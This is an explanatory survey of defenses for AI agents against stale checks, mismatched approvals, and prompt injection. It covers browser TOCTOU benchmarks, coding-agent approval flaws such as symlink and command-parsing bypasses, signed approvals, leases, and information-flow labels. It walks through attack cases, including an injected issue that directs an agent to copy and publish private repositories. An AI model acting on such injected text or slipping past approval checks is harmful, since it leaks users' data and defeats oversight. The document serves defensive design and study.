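*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one program checked a database record and then wrote to it as a separate step, while a second program changed records. When the second program's changes arrived at random, the check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. When the researchers placed each change between the check and the write, the rate was 45.5%, the same as with no check. Testing only under ordinary traffic, however heavy, would therefore have made the check appear to work.

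### Web pages that change while the agent is thinking

An agent that uses a browser has a gap within a single step. It looks at the page, thinks for several seconds, and clicks on whatever is there by then. Jiang and colleagues define the flaw precisely. Let s_c be the state of the page at the check and s_u its state at the use, and let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

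s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second part is the important one. Pages change all the time, and most changes leave the agent's target alone.

The researchers' benchmark, DynWeb, has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule. They added five real websites, including eBay, Yahoo Finance and Google Sheets, and ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

| Kind of change | Example | Artificial pages | Real sites | Agents affected |
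|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears over the link the agent is about to click | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that resisted layout changes (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) select a page element by its identity. The other seven click on a screen position, including Midscene, which also reads the page's structure but failed every layout test. Selecting by identity applies the operating system's first remedy, because an element's identity is a stable reference, unlike its screen position. It did not protect against the price change, because the "buy" button was still the same element.

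The results show what happens when a page changes at a bad moment, but they don't measure how often that happens. Some of the tests are also very strict. On two of the real sites, an agent failed if the share price or Bitcoin price it reported had changed by the time it answered, and those prices update every few seconds. Expiry fits the definition least well. The code on the page stays the same while the server stops accepting it, and the usual outcome is a failed login or endless retries, which is a nuisance but doesn't give anyone new authority.

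### Validating just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' defense works alongside the agent.

1. When the agent looks at the page, the software starts recording changes to the page's structure, its text, the attributes that affect how elements behave, and the size of visible elements.
2. The agent plans its next action.
3. Immediately before the action, the software inspects the record. If it is empty, the action runs.
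4. If anything has changed, the software cancels the action and tells the user.

The researchers tested the defense on one agent, a sample program from OpenAI. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run failed. With the defense, the failure rate fell from 100% to zero for all three kinds of change. A warning in the agent's instructions to watch for page updates made no difference. Similarly, rewriting requests had made almost no difference in TOCTOU-Bench.

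The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically spends reasoning. About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both at once. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, the wrong action ran 2 times in one and 3 times in the other. The page changes in these tests were timed without knowing exactly when the agent would act, so the rates apply to attackers who have to guess.

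A canceled action counts as a success in this test, so the zero doesn't show that the agent finished its tasks. The software cancels whenever it has recorded any change. Any such change meets the first half of the definition (s_c ≠ s_u), but it is dangerous only if it also meets the second half. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rotating advertisements and similar updates can cause needless interruptions, but they did not measure how many. On a busy news site, these interruptions could take up much of an agent's time.

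A check in the browser can also detect only changes that have reached the browser. If the price changes on the seller's server and the page hasn't refreshed, the check finds no change and the purchase goes ahead. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click for desktop agents. It found that comparing the screen again before the click caught visible changes but almost none that left the screen looking the same.

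Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could one day accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds, as databases have done for decades.

### Putting the condition into the write

A conditional write is a single instruction such as "mark this snapshot as released, if it is still validated and not yet released". The database tests the condition and performs the write as one operation. Zheng and colleagues compared several conditions on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role, in a PostgreSQL database. In some trials, a separate change made the action unsafe, for example because a validation had failed. In others, the change was harmless, such as an update to an audit field. The table gives the results when the researchers timed every such change for the worst moment.

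| What the system checks | Unsafe writes | Share of harmless changes that blocked the write | Trials with a safe, correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| The facts, in a separate step before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| In the write: nothing in the whole system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| In the write: this record has not changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| In the write: the facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
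| Authorization in a separate service, the other facts in the write | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last row describes many agent systems, in which a monitor decides whether a call is allowed and another service carries it out. Every unsafe write in that row happened because permission was revoked between the authorization check and the write. Checking the operational facts at the right moment did not prevent these writes, because the permission could also change. Zheng and colleagues recommend tying the authorization decision to the action it allows, for instance by having the service that performs the write validate a token for that decision.

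Checking whether the record has changed requires a version number to compare, and the check is safer when the surrounding software supplies that number than when the model does. When the system used the version number in the model's request, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of cases. Some models gave the wrong number, which sometimes matched the record's new version. Phi-4-mini, a small model, misstated the version in 43.7% of its requests. When the software stored the version it had served to the model, no unsafe write got through. Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, but they don't need to copy it if the software stores it.

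Testing the facts directly gave the best results in the table, but it protects only against hazards the designer thought to list. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left five hazards out of the conditions, such as an expired approval, and the check on the facts missed all five in every trial. Checking the record's version, a cruder method, stopped three of them because those changes had altered the record. The other two changed a quota and a list of references, which were stored elsewhere, and neither method detected them.

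Adding such a fact to the condition isn't always enough. In a further experiment, the rule was to delete an item only if nothing in a separate table referred to it. After the researchers added that test to the delete instruction, the database kept every item that had a reference already saved by another program. But if the other program was still saving the reference, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials, because the database evaluated the instruction against a snapshot taken before the reference existed. The researchers fixed this with a lock that both programs had to take before doing anything. It reduced the errors to zero and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. A lock works only if every program that can change the fact takes it.

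The content of a refusal message also affects how often an agent retries. Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often the model tried again. When models were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried 48.2% of the time. With the current record attached, the rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when they were told that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which one and given the current value. The models in this test were small, so current ones may retry less often. The database would have refused the retries anyway, but fewer retries waste less work and make people less tempted to loosen the rule.

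### The caterer's payment

The payment depends on at least four facts that can change while the assistant works: the caterer's account, whether anyone has already paid the invoice, whether the manager's approval still stands, and how much of the budget remains. Because all four are in the firm's own records, the firm's payment service can lock those records, check the four facts, mark the invoice as "payment in progress", and deduct the amount from the budget before releasing the lock. The assistant asks the service to pay a particular invoice and has no part in the check. The mark also prevents two helpers from paying the same invoice.

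The firm has to choose between checking the vendor's whole record for changes and checking only the account number. The broader check would stop the payment if a colleague had corrected the caterer's phone number, but also if someone had added a note saying "disputed, do not pay" in a field that no rule mentions. A firm that pays a few dozen invoices a week can tolerate the extra interruptions and should probably check the whole record. One that pays thousands would need to list the facts that matter and review the list after every mistake.

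The lock cannot extend to the bank, which knows nothing about the vendor directory, but a stable reference protects the payment there. If the instruction to the bank contains the account number that the service has just checked, a later edit to the directory cannot redirect the money. At worst, the firm pays an account that was correct when it sent the instruction.

Many outside services offer no conditional operation, so an agent using their web pages has to rely on a check just before it clicks. Some services let the buyer include a limit in the order, such as a maximum total price. The firm should use that option wherever it exists, because the seller's system then enforces the limit when it takes the order. Where a service offers neither, the firm can restrict the agent to purchases the firm could cancel or afford to get wrong, and have the agent prepare the rest for a person to submit.

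## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

A check can be sound and up to date and still fail, because the description it examined differs from the operation that follows. Let x be a request from the agent, Seen(x) the operation as the approver or the rule reads it, and Run(x) the operation the system carries out. The firm needs

Run(x) = Seen(x)

The action that was checked can differ from the action that runs, so a permitted action can pass the check and one that isn't permitted at that time can run instead. The two can differ from the start, and then shortening the time between the check and the run doesn't help. A name can lead to a different object, two programs can read the same command differently, or a tool can change after somebody approved it. Flaws disclosed in coding agents between July and October 2026 include all three problems.

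### A name that leads to another file

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, reports a flaw in six coding assistants. The assistants followed symbolic links, which are file entries that point to other files, without first checking where they led. An approval prompt could therefore name a harmless project file while the edit changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer.

| Product | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
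|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed in May |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report but announced no fix |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report but announced no fix |
| Claude Code | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |

Anthropic argued that the user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, because trusting a folder doesn't mean agreeing to changes outside it, and software can find where a link leads far more easily than a person can. Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and neither company explains the discrepancy. Wiz found that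 versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user.

An accurate prompt would not have been enough for every product, because Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the file before the user could answer, and Augment showed no prompt.

### A command that two programs read differently

KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) summarizes five advisories on agent software published between 13 and 16 October 2026. In Mistral Vibe and Roo Code, the code that checked commands against the allowed list interpreted them differently from Bash, the program that ran them, so a forbidden command could pass as an allowed one. Mistral fixed this in version 2.25.4 (CVE-2026-109429). Roo Code's flaw (CVE-2026-110202) will not be fixed because its developers archived the project in May.

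The Claude Agent SDK for Python, a toolkit for building agents, had a similar problem. It passed a session identifier unchecked to another program, which could treat it as an option. The flaw affected only applications that accepted identifiers from outsiders, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.121 (CVE-2026-96620).

The other two advisories describe a simpler failure, in which the agent didn't ask for approval. Before version 26.8.3, JetBrains Junie CLI could run code through an untrusted project's tool settings (CVE-2026-111091). Z.ai's ZCode connected to any tool server that a project listed (CVE-2026-88755), and its advisory doesn't make clear whether newer versions fix this.

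Mistral released its fix a month before the advisory, and Anthropic released its fix three months before. A firm that updates its agents only when an advisory appears would have stayed exposed until then.

### A tool that changes after approval

A plugin marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit, which is one saved version of its code. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents handled these pins. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI never verified that the code they installed matched the reviewed commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code.

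*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 contain fixes. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix, and the discontinued Gemini CLI will not get one.

Unpinned plugins offer even less assurance. Red Hat (2026) points out that reinstalling one fetches whatever code is on the default branch at that moment. The user has also approved only the installation, not each script or server the plugin later calls.

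### Resolving the request before anyone decides

Zhou and Zhang's survey covers three designs that address these mismatches. ZTAC identifies which object a request refers to, SUDP ties an approval to one operation, and ETDI detects changes in a tool's definition.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes ZTAC, a prototype for coding agents. ZTAC keeps the agent in a sandbox where it cannot read project files, start programs or use the network. The agent sends each request to a broker, a separate program that resolves the request before applying any rule.

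- For a file, the broker follows links as the operating system would, then records the file's real location and the number that identifies it on the disk.
- For a command, it maps the program's name to one particular program file and keeps the arguments as a list, so that no shell has to interpret a line of text.
- For a web address, it parses the text once and later connects to the parsed address.

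This removes the cause of the Mistral Vibe and Roo Code flaws, because the rule and the execution use the same parsed result. But parsing a command can't show what an interpreter such as Python will do with a script. ZTAC therefore runs every program in another sandbox, with file rules generated from the same policy. That sandbox blocks anything that would need approval, since a running program has no way to request it.

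After the broker resolves a request, the request's details must not change while a person reviews it. ZTAC stores the complete arguments and shows the reviewer the resolved operation. If the agent asks to read "config.txt" and that name links to a password file, the reviewer sees the password file's name. The agent can also attach a reason, which the broker displays but never uses to authorize anything. An approval screen should label the reason as the agent's words, because injected text may have shaped it.

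Approval requests for long content need both a hash and a readable display. A hash is a short value computed from data, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. When an agent asks to write a file, ZTAC includes a hash of the new content, which ties the request to that exact text. A person can't judge the content from its hash, so the screen also has to show the text or the changes to it.

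### Binding the approval to one operation

SUDP, which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose, separates the agent from the credential it needs. The agent proposes an operation, the user approves it on a trusted device, and a custodian that holds the credential carries it out. The description of the operation, o, has three parts:

- the action: its type, the credential it uses, and limits such as the payee and the amount
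- the parties: who may use the approval, and who may receive any secret it releases
- the validity: when the approval expires and how many times it can be used.

The custodian issues a random value r that works only once. With H as the hash function and a fixed label for this kind of approval, the user's device computes

β = H(label, r, H(o))

and signs β with a passkey, a signing key that never leaves the device. When the approval arrives, the custodian marks r as used, computes β again from the description it received, and verifies the signature. If the agent has changed the account or the amount since the user approved, the new β won't match the signed one and the custodian refuses.

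Yu and colleagues identify bank payment confirmation as the closest precedent. Under European payment rules, for example, a customer's confirmation applies to a particular payee and amount. But the customer deals directly with a trusted banking app, while SUDP has to handle proposals from an agent that may be working for an attacker.

Yu and colleagues prove that nobody can use an approval for a different operation, given standard cryptographic assumptions and three conditions that cryptography cannot guarantee. The description must contain every detail that affects what the credential is used for, the user's device must display it completely and accurately, and the custodian's action must follow from it alone, with no later input from the agent. The misleading prompts in GhostApproval would break the display condition, and a signature would then prove only that the user approved something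 they couldn't see.

The device and the custodian must also encode the description the same way. If one program writes $2,600 as "2.600" and another reads it as $2.60, the payment will be wrong even though the signature is valid. Storing amounts as whole cents with a currency code avoids this.

The protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call that took 0.45 milliseconds without it. The test simulated the passkey in software and left out the time a person takes to decide, which would account for nearly all the delay in practice.

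A user can also sign an ordered list of operations, which would suit a batch of month-end payments if the screen showed every payment. An approval can allow unlimited uses until it expires, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. In that case the user signs only the limits of a standing rule, and nobody sees the individual actions. SUDP cannot protect a user who approves a harmful operation that the screen described correctly, or a firm if an attacker has taken over its custodian.

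### Checking again when the action runs

As the pinned plugins show, a record of what somebody approved is useless if nothing compares it with what runs.

In ZTAC, an approval applies to one agent, one tool, one set of arguments and one resolved object. It lasts ten minutes and works once. When the agent presents it, the broker resolves the request again and checks every part against the approval. To read a file, the broker opens the path one folder at a time, refuses any link, and confirms that it has reached the file it recorded earlier. These steps use stable references, which programmers adopted to deal with file races. The guarantee assumes that nothing outside ZTAC changes the project during the request, which may not hold if a developer is editing the same files.

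Commey found eight flaws in the prototype, and seven were mismatches of the kind ZTAC was built to prevent. In one, an approval covered the wording of a request but not the actual file that the name in the request referred to. In another, an approval to commit changes to a project's history didn't cover which changes to commit. Adding the resolved file and the state of the repository to the approval fixed both. Since a specialist working on this problem made the mistake seven times, other developers have probably made it in their own approval code.

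Commey tested ZTAC and two simpler designs against 74 scripted attacks, which included reproductions of GhostApproval and nine other published flaws.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Published flaws that still worked, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 10 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 6 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 0 |

Both successful attacks on ZTAC sent a disguised secret to an address that the policy allowed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates ZTAC's advantage, because the simpler designs had no approval step and were bound to fail against all six attacks on approvals. Commey wrote both the system and the attacks. ZTAC held another 14 attacks for a reviewer, and these counted as contained in the test. If reviewers approved them as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, about 12 of the 14 would succeed. The resolved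 names on the screen might help reviewers reject more of them, but the study included no real reviewers.

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. A firm would probably have to relax some rules for particular projects.

### Asking again when a tool changes

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to the Model Context Protocol that makes changes to a tool visible. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. When the user approves the tool, the agent's software stores the version and a hash of the definition, then compares them with any definition it receives later.

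| What the software finds | What ETDI does |
|---|---|
| The signature is invalid | Rejects the tool |
| The version is newer | Asks the user again |
| The version is the same but the content has changed | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| The version is older | Leaves the decision to local policy |

A firm should be stricter about the last two cases and refuse both by default, which is safer than asking a user who has no way to investigate. ETDI's rules require a new version number for every change, so changed content under the same number means that the provider has made a mistake or somebody has misused its signing key. An older version may bring back a flaw that the provider had fixed.

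The signature covers the tool's definition but not the code on the provider's server. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents under the same name and version. ETDI allows the definition to include a hash of the tool's technical interface, but the provider could add the search without changing that interface. The stored hash would still match, so the user would not be asked to approve the change. The user's protection would then depend on limits enforced outside the tool, such as a sandbox that blocks access to the documents folder.

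Code that runs on the firm's own computers is easier to check, because the agent's software can hash the code itself. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* likewise recommends that approval of project settings that can start programs apply to the content that will run, not the folder it sits in, so a changed setting needs a new approval.

For remote services, Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which list what a tool may read, send and change. Reviewers could compare the contracts of two versions, along with the developer's notes and the network traffic they observe. If a contract omits an effect, every check based on it would miss that effect, so this approach also needs evidence from outside the provider.

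Bhatt and colleagues report no measurements of ETDI, and they expect repeated approvals to be a burden on users. The firm can reduce that burden by choosing who receives each approval request. The office manager can judge a payment to the caterer, but a new version of the vendor lookup should go to whoever maintains the firm's software.

### An approval for the caterer's invoice

The caterer's $2,600 invoice needs the manager's approval. The firm's payment service holds the bank credential, so the assistant can only propose the payment. Before the manager's screen appears, the service finds the caterer's record in the vendor directory and takes the account number from there. She then signs a description with these fields:

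- payee: the caterer's vendor record, at its current version
- account: the full number, ending 4471
- amount: 260,000 cents, in US dollars
- invoice: its number and a hash of the file
- uses: one, within the next hour.

When the payment is due to run, the service verifies her signature and compares each field with the firm's records.

| What changes after she approves | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
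| The assistant submits a different payee, account or amount | The signature doesn't match, so the service refuses |
| A colleague edits the caterer's bank details | The record's version has changed, so the service asks her again |
| A colleague corrects the caterer's phone number | The service asks her again, although the payment is unaffected |
| The caterer sends a corrected invoice | The file's hash differs, so the new invoice needs a new approval |
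| The assistant submits the same payment twice | The first attempt spent the only use, so the service refuses the second |
| The firm updates the payment service | The approval still matches, unless the description includes the software's version |
| The manager changes her mind | Her signature is still valid, so the service needs a separate record of withdrawn approvals |

The firm could leave the record's version out of the description to avoid needless questions. The service should then at least compare the signed account number with the directory before paying, in case the caterer has closed that account.

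The signature can't correct an overstated bill, so the manager's screen should show the invoice total next to the price the firm agreed to when it ordered the food.

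## Time limits, and restrictions that outlast a permission

The manager's signed approval for the $2,600 invoice works for an hour, after which the payment service refuses it without anyone having to withdraw it. This approval is a lease, a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. The service that checks a lease needs only a clock to enforce the time limit. Other ways of ending a permission depend on someone noticing that the agent no longer needs it, and an early withdrawal takes time to reach every service that holds a copy of the credential.

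Parkinson and colleagues tie the length of a lease to how much a permission can change. They give reading a weight w of 1, writing a weight of 3, and administration, which includes changing who may do what, a weight of 9. The longest lease is

60 / w minutes

so an agent can hold a read permission for 60 minutes, a write permission for 20 and an administrative one for less than 7.

The credential must expire no later than the lease. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, can issue a token limited to named repositories, but the token lasts an hour. A 20-minute lease needs either a way to cancel the token early or an intermediary that holds the token and stops using it when the lease ends. A lease also doesn't limit the number of actions. A model that takes 5 to 15 seconds to choose each step can make 80 to 240 calls in 20 minutes, so permission to pay also needs a limit on uses. If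 the agent can renew a lease just by asking, each renewal is a new grant, with the same risk that the system will approve a request from an agent misled by an email.

### What remains when a permission ends

When a lease runs out, A(t) shrinks, but the agent still has what it read. Let Read(t) be everything the agent has read by step t of a session. Whatever happens to its permissions,

Read(t) ⊆ Read(t+1)

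until someone discards the session's context and notes.

Suppose the assistant gets ten minutes' access to the firm's purchase ledger to check the caterer's invoice. After that access expires, the prices that rival caterers charged are still in the assistant's context, and its reply to the caterer could include them. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access to a source can block future reads, but that stored information needs its own controls and nobody can recall information already delivered.

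The caterer's email causes a different problem. Even if the assistant loses access to the inbox before it gains permission to pay, an instruction hidden in the email would still be in its context when it chose the payment. Granting each permission only when needed therefore doesn't fully separate reading from paying, even though the assistant never holds both permissions at once. To keep them apart, the system has to restrict the agent based on what it has already read, and keep that restriction after the permission to read has ended.

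### Rules based on what a program has read

Military computer security had such rules by the 1970s. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives every program and file an integrity level. Under its low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level:

new level = min(program's level, file's level)

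The program may then change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that information cannot travel from a low-level file to a higher one under this policy, even through a chain of programs. Willison and Bista have a very similar rule for language models, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

Biba thought the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program can disable itself by reading the wrong file, and the only remedy is to restart it. He described two alternatives, and each of the three policies would handle the caterer's invoice differently.

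- Under the low-water-mark policy, the assistant may open the email but can't pay afterwards.
- Under strict integrity, an assistant with permission to pay can't open the email at all. It never loses a permission by accident, but much of what it needs is out of reach.
- Under the ring policy, the assistant may read anything and still pay, and its own program must judge whether what it read is sound. Prompt injection shows how unreliable a language model is at this.

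The Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989, applies similar reasoning to secrets. They wrote it with consultants who advise competing companies in mind. A consultant may start with any client, but once she has read one bank's files, she may not read a rival bank's. She may still read an oil company's files. Finishing the work for the first bank doesn't lift the restriction, because she still knows what she read.

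A further rule restricts writing, because she could otherwise copy the first bank's secrets into the oil company's files, where a colleague who advises the rival bank might read them. She may write to a client's files only if she has read no other client's files, except for information disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes. A consultant who has read two clients' files therefore cannot write to either client's files.

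Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a test that a developer can apply by hand. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, it should act only with a person's approval or another reliable check. The caterer's invoice needs all three because it involves an outsider's email, the firm's bank account and a payment.

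A session with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can change a public software project might add malicious code to the project without access to private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a user may confirm a request without checking it.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which combines leases with a Rule of Two that tracks the whole session. It sets three limits.

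- The baseline is the authority the agent holds at rest.
- The envelope is the most it may hold unless its owner changes the policy. Other schemes call this limit a ceiling.
- The ceiling, in this proposal, is a list of combinations that the agent may never have, such as Meta's three properties together. The organization's security staff write it.

An issuer outside the model hands out credentials and enforces the limits. It also records the properties of every permission the agent has held since the session began. These properties are "sticky", meaning they stay with the session after the lease ends. The session ends only when someone discards the agent's context. Helper agents inherit the record, and the agent can't clear it by asking for a new session, because only the owner can start one.

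Meta's rule is looser in that it lets an agent browse the web, permanently switch off outside communication, and then open internal systems. The elastic scheme would block the last step because the old channel still counts against the session. Meta's rule makes sense for an ordinary connection, which can't leak what the agent reads after it closes. The elastic scheme protects against an agent that used the channel to set up something lasting, such as a rule that forwards mail to an outsider.

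Within the limits, every permission above the baseline has a running cost. Let φ be the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session has already collected. The issuer calculates a multiplier:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

With Meta's three properties, s is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses the third outright. If permission g has weight w(g), the cost per minute is

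s × Σ h(g) × w(g)

where the sum covers every permission above the baseline. The factor h(g) starts at 1 and rises with recent requests, including refused ones. In the example that Parkinson and colleagues give, each earlier request adds 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes.

The agent's permissions draw on a budget that holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover ten minutes at the new rate of use, and otherwise asks the owner. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every permission above the baseline. The agent's planning model has access to figures for how much of the budget each tool would use and how much is going to unused permissions, and it can give permissions up early.

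The budget guarantees a limit on exposure whatever the model does. Exposure is the sum of each extra permission's weight multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it. Over any period, it cannot exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any additions the owner approves. Without additions, the limit for an hour is 900, equivalent to 15 read permissions held for the whole hour. The multipliers lower the real figure.

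### A build fix and an injected instruction

The example is a coding agent whose user works on two public repositories (stores of code and its history) and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline permissions let it read issues in the public repositories. Anyone can post an issue, so every session starts with untrusted input.

In one task, the agent has to repair a failing build. It leases read access to the code for 1.5 units a minute and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then asks for write access. Writing to a public repository counts as an outside channel, so s rises to 3 and the total cost to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later, the agent saves the fix and gives up both permissions:

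6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 20 × 12 = 240 units.

This comparison combines two savings. An agent that asked for both permissions at once but gave them up after 12 minutes would have used 144 units. Releasing them early accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and asking in stages accounts for the other 51. The budget wouldn't have forced the agent to do either, because under the plan that used more units, the agent would still have had 460 of its 600 units after refilling. The saving therefore depends on the model choosing the plan that uses fewer units even when it has plenty for the other.

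In another task, the user asks for a summary of a public repository's issues. One issue contains an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it.

| Minute | What the agent requests | What the issuer does |
|---|---|---|
| 92 to 99 | Read access to one private repository a minute | Grants all eight requests, while the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
| 96 | A pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository | Refuses, because the session already has untrusted input and private data |
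| 100 | A ninth private repository | Asks the owner, because the budget can't cover it, and adds the next 21 requests to the same question |
| Just after 110 | | Withdraws all eight read permissions, because the budget has run out |
| 125 | Another pull request | Refuses, because the session still counts the private data |

The ceiling prevented the disclosure both times. The budget limited the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is ample time to copy them, so with the budget alone, less code might have leaked, but some still could have. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the ceiling cover any authority whose misuse can't be undone, or that a person approve each use. The ceiling depends on correct labels. If someone had labeled a tool with network access as having no outside channel, the issuer would have allowed the agent to use it.

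All of this comes from a short simulation with numbers chosen to make the scheme's behavior visible, and Parkinson and colleagues say it is not an empirical result. Nobody has yet shown that planning models respond to such costs. A model might ignore them, or save units by leaving tasks unfinished. An earlier scheme that charged people for access relied on their wish to avoid an audit, which an agent doesn't have. The researchers cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. They propose comparing agents that see no costs, agents told to prefer less privilege, agents that see costs, and agents that see costs and have an enforced budget.

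An injected instruction could also make the agent waste its budget, leaving too little for legitimate work. The owner would then have to approve more requests.

### Label creep

Restrictions accumulate if they never expire. Under the elastic scheme, a session that has combined untrusted input with private data can't write publicly, even if the user wants to move some of their own private code into a public project. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, known as label creep. Anything that sensitive information contributes to is treated as sensitive too, so the rules block more and more harmless work.

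More detailed labels slow the process. In FIDES, each piece of data has a label that says whether it is trusted and who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures that Marco isn't allowed to see, and Marco has sent a separate message. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. This restriction is right if the reply mentions the figures, but it also applies if the reply only confirms a lunch. After a morning of email from many people, the agent may be unable to answer any of them without approval. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove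 that further reading can't remove such a block, because a new item can never increase trust or add permitted readers.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o with no attacks. They labeled everything an ordinary agent read and blocked calls that broke the policy. The share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack, and from 75.0% to 37.0% in office work. Completion did not fall for travel tasks, because the policy let the agent use many travel tools after reading untrusted text.

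Label creep is worse for an agent than for an ordinary program, where the steps that depend on a sensitive condition eventually end. *Trident* points out that an agent makes a new decision after every observation, so each decision can depend on everything the agent has read. Trident therefore measures untrusted influence in bits instead of passing labels through its planner.

Dividing the work among several agents helps, because each has its own context. Gregory and colleagues simulated 5 to 20 agents doing random tasks of 20 tool calls, without using language models. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. That share fell with more agents, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. Direct links between agents also helped, because an intermediary takes on the label of any message it passes along. But if every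 agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20.

Even an ideal layout didn't eliminate the problem in the simulation. The simulation used random tasks and had no way to remove a label, so its figures don't predict the loss in a real office. The result does suggest that designers will need some way to lift or avoid restrictions, however they arrange the agents.

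### Hiding text until the agent needs it

FIDES avoids much of the creep by limiting what the planning model reads. For the caterer's invoice, it could work as follows.

1. The email arrives with a label on each field. The planning model sees the trusted fields, such as a date the mail system recorded. FIDES stores the untrusted fields in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading, like Trident's handles.
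2. If the model needs a fact, such as whether the email contains an invoice, it asks a separate model without tools, as in Trident, and fixes the form of the answer in advance.
3. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, with a label that records its form. The planning model can then inspect the answer. The policy may let the agent act after reading a "yes" or "no" from an untrusted email, because it carries only one bit, while still blocking it after it reads free text.
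4. Before each call, FIDES checks the labels on the decision and on its details. A policy can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

Hiding only the data that would add a restriction leaves the model more to work with than hiding every result. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks, 47.6% of Slack tasks and 59.0% of office tasks, well above the labeled ordinary agent but below the agent with no protection. In travel, it completed 41.0%, while the labeled ordinary agent completed 73.0%. GPT-4o often confused the variables, and some of the loss remained when the checks were off. OpenAI's o1 handled the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models would probably lose less. The tests did not force answers into a fixed form, so they don't show how well step 3 works.

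As in Trident, the email can still mislead the separate model into a false answer. FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the agent books a meeting room only when a confidential email mentions a merger, anyone who can see the booking learns something about the email. Inspecting free text has another drawback. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, once the model has read one untrusted variable that the user hasn't endorsed, the whole context is untrusted and hiding the other variables no longer reduces interruptions.

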